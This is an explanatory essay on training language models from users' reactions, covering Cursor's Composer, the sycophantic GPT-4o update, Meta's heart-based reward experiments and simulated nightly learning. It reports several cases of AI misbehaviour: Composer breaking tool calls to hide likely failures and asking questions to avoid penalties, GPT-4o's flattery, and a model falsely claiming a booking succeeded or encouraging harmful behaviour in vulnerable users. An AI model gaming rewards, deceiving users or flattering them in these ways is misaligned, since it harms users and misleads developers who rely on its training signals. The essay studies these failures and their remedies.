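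This difference matters when a model trains on a peer's answers. Suppose the model would write a certain correct proof with probability 0.001, while its peer writes it with probability 0.1. Treating the peer's proofs as the model's own would overestimate how often the model currently writes this one. The standard correction weights each copy of the proof by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, just as the advertising example reweighted clicks. This removes the bias but leaves almost no weight on the proof the model most needs to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore add the peer's correct answer as a separate training example, which makes sense if the aim is a better policy rather than an accurate estimate of the current one.

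For the same reason, a loss of variety isn't always a failure. If users want one working program, a model that succeeds 59.5% of the time is better than one that succeeds 35% of the time, even if it has almost lost method B. An agent that only had to minimise variance could likewise choose the best gain with both coefficients wrong. Losing method B matters if the model gets many attempts, or if the developer later introduces a stricter test that only method B can pass.

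## Language models trained on users' reactions

Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but only the user knows whether it does what they wanted. Developers therefore also train language models on *deployment feedback*, a training signal taken from how users react to a deployed model. The model's outputs then affect its training through the reactions of users, who may thank it for a failed attempt, overlook a mistake or leave without commenting.

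### A new model every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, began training its coding model Composer this way in 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards.
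3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

Cursor trains on real users' reactions rather than simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than computers. The whole training cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come from the model being updated, or nearly the same one. The signal is still noisy and requires large batches.

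Cursor evaluated Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random. Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error.

### Separating the response from the task

In control terms, Composer is the policy and its response is the action. The user and the user's code form the system, and the user's reaction is the outcome. Task difficulty and user type are possible common causes, because each can influence both the response and the reaction.

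Suppose a model receives 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and writes a plan first on 10 of the easy tasks and 40 of the hard ones. With a plan, it solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Without a plan, it solves 80% and 10%. Planning raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on both kinds of task, but the overall logged success rate is 34% with a plan and 66% without, because the model plans mostly when the task is hard. A developer who rewarded each kind of response by its average result would train the model to stop planning.

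Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove this bias, but nobody records difficulty directly. However, the model can respond only to its input: the request, the code and the earlier conversation. A log that stores all of this therefore contains everything that made the model more or less likely to plan. The remaining variation comes from the random sampling of tokens, which acts as a probing signal. The software that runs the model can record the exact token probabilities, but Jackson and colleagues don't report whether Cursor keeps them.

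As with partial world models, the bias can return if a reward model has less information than the policy had. For example, a chatbot might answer more warmly because its stored memory includes that a user is lonely. A reward model given only today's conversation could then attribute reactions typical of lonely users to the warm tone.

A/B assignment is also random, with known probabilities, but it compares whole versions. It could serve as an instrument for the effect of planning only if the versions differed in nothing besides planning that affects users' reactions.

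### Failures that left no record

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. Its policy therefore controlled which of its failures entered the training data.

Suppose again that there are 50 easy tasks, of which the model solves 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it solves 20%. Its true success rate is 55%. If it breaks a tool call on every hard task and the developer discards the records of those tasks, the recorded success rate rises to 90%, while the number of tasks the model solves falls from 55 to 45.

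If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, an honest attempt at a hard task earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call that is discarded effectively earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, they would then earn −1, making an honest attempt the better choice. Reweighting the remaining records would not have worked, because they included no hard tasks.

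The second failure arose because part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Nothing in the reward function reversed this incentive, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring. Although the log contained the questions, the reward didn't account for their consequences.

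A fixed penalty on questions would be a poor remedy because some requests are ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues report only that Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. One possible solution is to give each question credit for how the task eventually ends, minus a small deduction for the user's time. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the deduction is 0.1. If a question raises the success rate on a hard task from 20% to 60%, the average reward rises from −0.6 to 0.2, which is much more than the deduction. On an easy task, a question might raise the success rate only from 90% to 92%, which adds 0.04 to the average reward, so asking would be a bad choice.

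This kind of selection can also distort the evaluation. If Cursor measured the share of Composer's edits that persisted, Composer could raise that share by avoiding difficult edits. Dissatisfied follow-ups can become less common because users are happier or because unhappy users leave without writing one. The number of tasks completed per assigned user, including users who left, would be harder to inflate.

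Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated benchmark, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for broken code, which users notice and dislike, but less so for behaviour that users enjoy.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began to restore the previous version of the model the next day.

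The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, most offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive user data.

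The A/B tests may well have correctly measured differences in approval between versions, since random assignment removes the influence of task difficulty and user type. But they couldn't show whether approval is a good measure of what users need. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results are favorable.

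### Training for approval

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update included several other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

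| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the larger gain runs from about 19% to 37%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even when one user sent several.

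The goodbyes are a clear case of confounding, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when people tend to say goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The strongest version began to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye at every turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Even if each goodbye did double the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues found that the main visible change was a more cheerful tone.

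Training on approval can have worse effects when some users reward harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the model lower when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

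In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when these users made up only 2% of the total. It treated the others normally. Such targeting is hard to detect from average approval. If a harmful strategy raised approval by 40 percentage points among 2% of users, the developer would see a 0.8-point improvement in overall approval.

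These experiments show that the incentive is enough to produce targeting, but not how often targeting happens in practice. Other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues included hints in the vulnerable users' background descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations may contain weaker hints.

The countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

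### Gains from user interactions

Several studies from 2026 report improvements. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, they compared each of eight new versions with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much active users used them, by up to 19.4%.

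Version 12 failed, with 2.9% less use among active users. On conversations from real users, the reward model had scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. On internal test conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, much as planners exploit errors in a world model. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

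The random assignment makes the gains in use convincing, but users' reactions explain only part of them. Nie and colleagues found the reactions too noisy to be the main reward signal, so trained annotators supplied it. The researchers used predictions of two reactions, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, only to select training examples. New features also contributed to the gains. Letting users request images, for example, raised regular use by 1.7%. More use also doesn't prove that people benefited, since the reminder to sleep kept users awake.

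In a ten-day A/B test on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, *AIGQ* (2026) found that daily updates based on clicks raised the click-through rate of suggested searches. Clicks were also the reward, so this test can't show whether users who clicked were satisfied.

Users' messages contain more information than a click or a heart. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability of each token in a response twice, with and without the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for only yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Given the complaint, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training makes the model less likely to add them.

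Researchers trained models on 14,000 logged conversations that a filter had selected for signs of feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With unfiltered conversations, the results were 50.7% and 13.4. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

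Because other models had written the logged responses and the log didn't contain their token probabilities, Kleine Buening and colleagues had to use a training objective that they acknowledge is biased. The data were also selective, since they excluded about 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations for having no follow-up message. Those users may have been satisfied or may have given up. More importantly, the benchmark results come from training on a fixed log and don't show what happens when a model repeatedly learns from reactions to its own responses. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from fixed data and leaves repeated online learning to future work.

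In some jobs, users correct the model's work because they are responsible for the result. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud on the code that programmers finally left in place. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

This compares successive months rather than randomly assigned groups, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer difficult suggestions. Dong and colleagues found that too many training examples with an empty completion made the model tend to suggest nothing. They settled on one empty example for every ten others, with a smaller share in larger datasets. The share of all code that the model wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so making fewer suggestions can't explain the whole improvement. But this increase of about 9% is much smaller than the 39% increase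 in the acceptance rate.

### A model that learned every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used 127 simulated runs of up to a year to test how long such learning lasts. In the main experiments, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. These runs differed mainly in which judge they used.

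When attempts were judged by the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. In one run, it was still 61 after a year. A model that judged its own attempts reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long test, models that also used the user's words to judge their own attempts ended at an average of 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model to judge attempts from the users' reactions. When users behaved realistically, one version of this judge misclassified polite goodbyes after failed attempts as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such attempts on the first night. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of the accepted attempts were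 failures. This judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the late decline open.

Across 97 runs, those with a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have lower scores on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence, because all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs in which a frozen model read the reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

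The shopping task exaggerates how quickly a model can improve or collapse, because nearly all of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, and a collapsed model had mostly stopped buying. A few examples may have less influence when the model is larger or the task is more varied.

In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. They sincerely thanked it for failed work, so a more accurate reading of their words would not have revealed the failures. Of the conversations that the judge accepted, 80% were failures. A model with 1.7 billion parameters went from solving 23% of tasks to 4% in 30 days. The same lack of information about outcomes led to false claims in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

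Even with the true outcome as the judge, the customer-service score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the successful examples involved airlines, and the model improved on airline tasks while its scores on shop orders and phone problems fell. With three runs per condition, the overall difference between the two judges could be due to chance, but the gap on airline tasks was large (35% versus 2%).

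### Which remedies work here

The most dependable way to measure what deployment feedback has changed is a randomised holdout, which keeps a random group of users on an older model. It needs many prompts because reactions are rare. Han and colleagues' test used a million prompts per version, and the standard error was about 4.5% of the baseline rate of hearts. Reducing it to 1%, which is enough to detect an effect of 2 or 3%, would take 20 million prompts per version.

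A seven-day test also spans more than 30 of Cursor's five-hour cycles, so a holdout can show that something went wrong that week but not which update caused it. To measure the effect of the feedback, a developer would have to train a second model with the same new features but without the users' reactions. This is practical as an occasional check, but hardly for every cycle.

Recording probabilities takes little effort and should be routine, because developers can use them to correct for differences between the model that produced the data and the one in training, as reweighting clicks did in advertising. But small differences multiply over long responses. If two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token in the same direction, the weight for a 200-token response is about 7 or 1/7 instead of 1. Nie and colleagues use such weights in training but limit how much a single response can change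 the model, and Cursor's frequent updates keep the differences small. Recorded probabilities are most useful for simple choices, such as whether to ask a question or make an edit.

Delayed outcomes would expose many of the failures described in this section. A user who thanks a model for a booking may later find that there is no ticket. The developer may be able to detect the failure sooner, because the booking tool's error is already in the system's records. Checking those records for a random sample of conversations, or running a test suite on a sample of code edits, would reveal failures that users can't see.

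Other outcomes arrive too late for rapid training. A month contains about 144 five-hour cycles, so developers have to record which version produced each response. In a long task, it is also hard to tell which action led to the outcome. Cursor says this is a growing problem for its later model Composer 2.5, whose runs can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. Han and colleagues add that long-term outcomes, such as whether users return, are harder to predict from a single response. Delayed outcomes are therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep a version than for updating the model every few hours.

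A fixed reference model limits how far training can move the policy, but doesn't ensure that it moves in a good direction. Han and colleagues penalised distance from the original model, and the trained model still said goodbye more often. Nie and colleagues' reference was an average of earlier versions that moved along with the model, so it limited each step more than the total drift. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and reported gains over several rounds of deployment, but in text games where the environment returned the result of each move.

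A frozen judge of users' reactions also goes out of date. One of Meta's reward models predicted annotators' preferences in live chats with 61% accuracy on the newest batch in its training data, but only 50%, no better than chance, on a batch from the following month. Developers can retrain the judge on newly verified outcomes while keeping an old version of the policy for comparison.

The need for consent limits both data collection and experiments. Conversations and code can contain private information, and a developer can't ethically give vulnerable users harmful advice to measure its effect. OpenAI planned to let volunteers test some models before release. Volunteers may differ from other users, but random assignment among them would still give a fair comparison for that group.

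Users also change while the model learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and their model adapted quickly. With real users, a developer needs to know whether the model caused the change. Adapting makes sense if people changed for their own reasons, but if the model changed them, it may reinforce an effect that nobody wanted. A long-running holdout group can help distinguish these causes, as long as the people who stay in it remain similar to those who stay in the other group and the two groups have little influence on each other.
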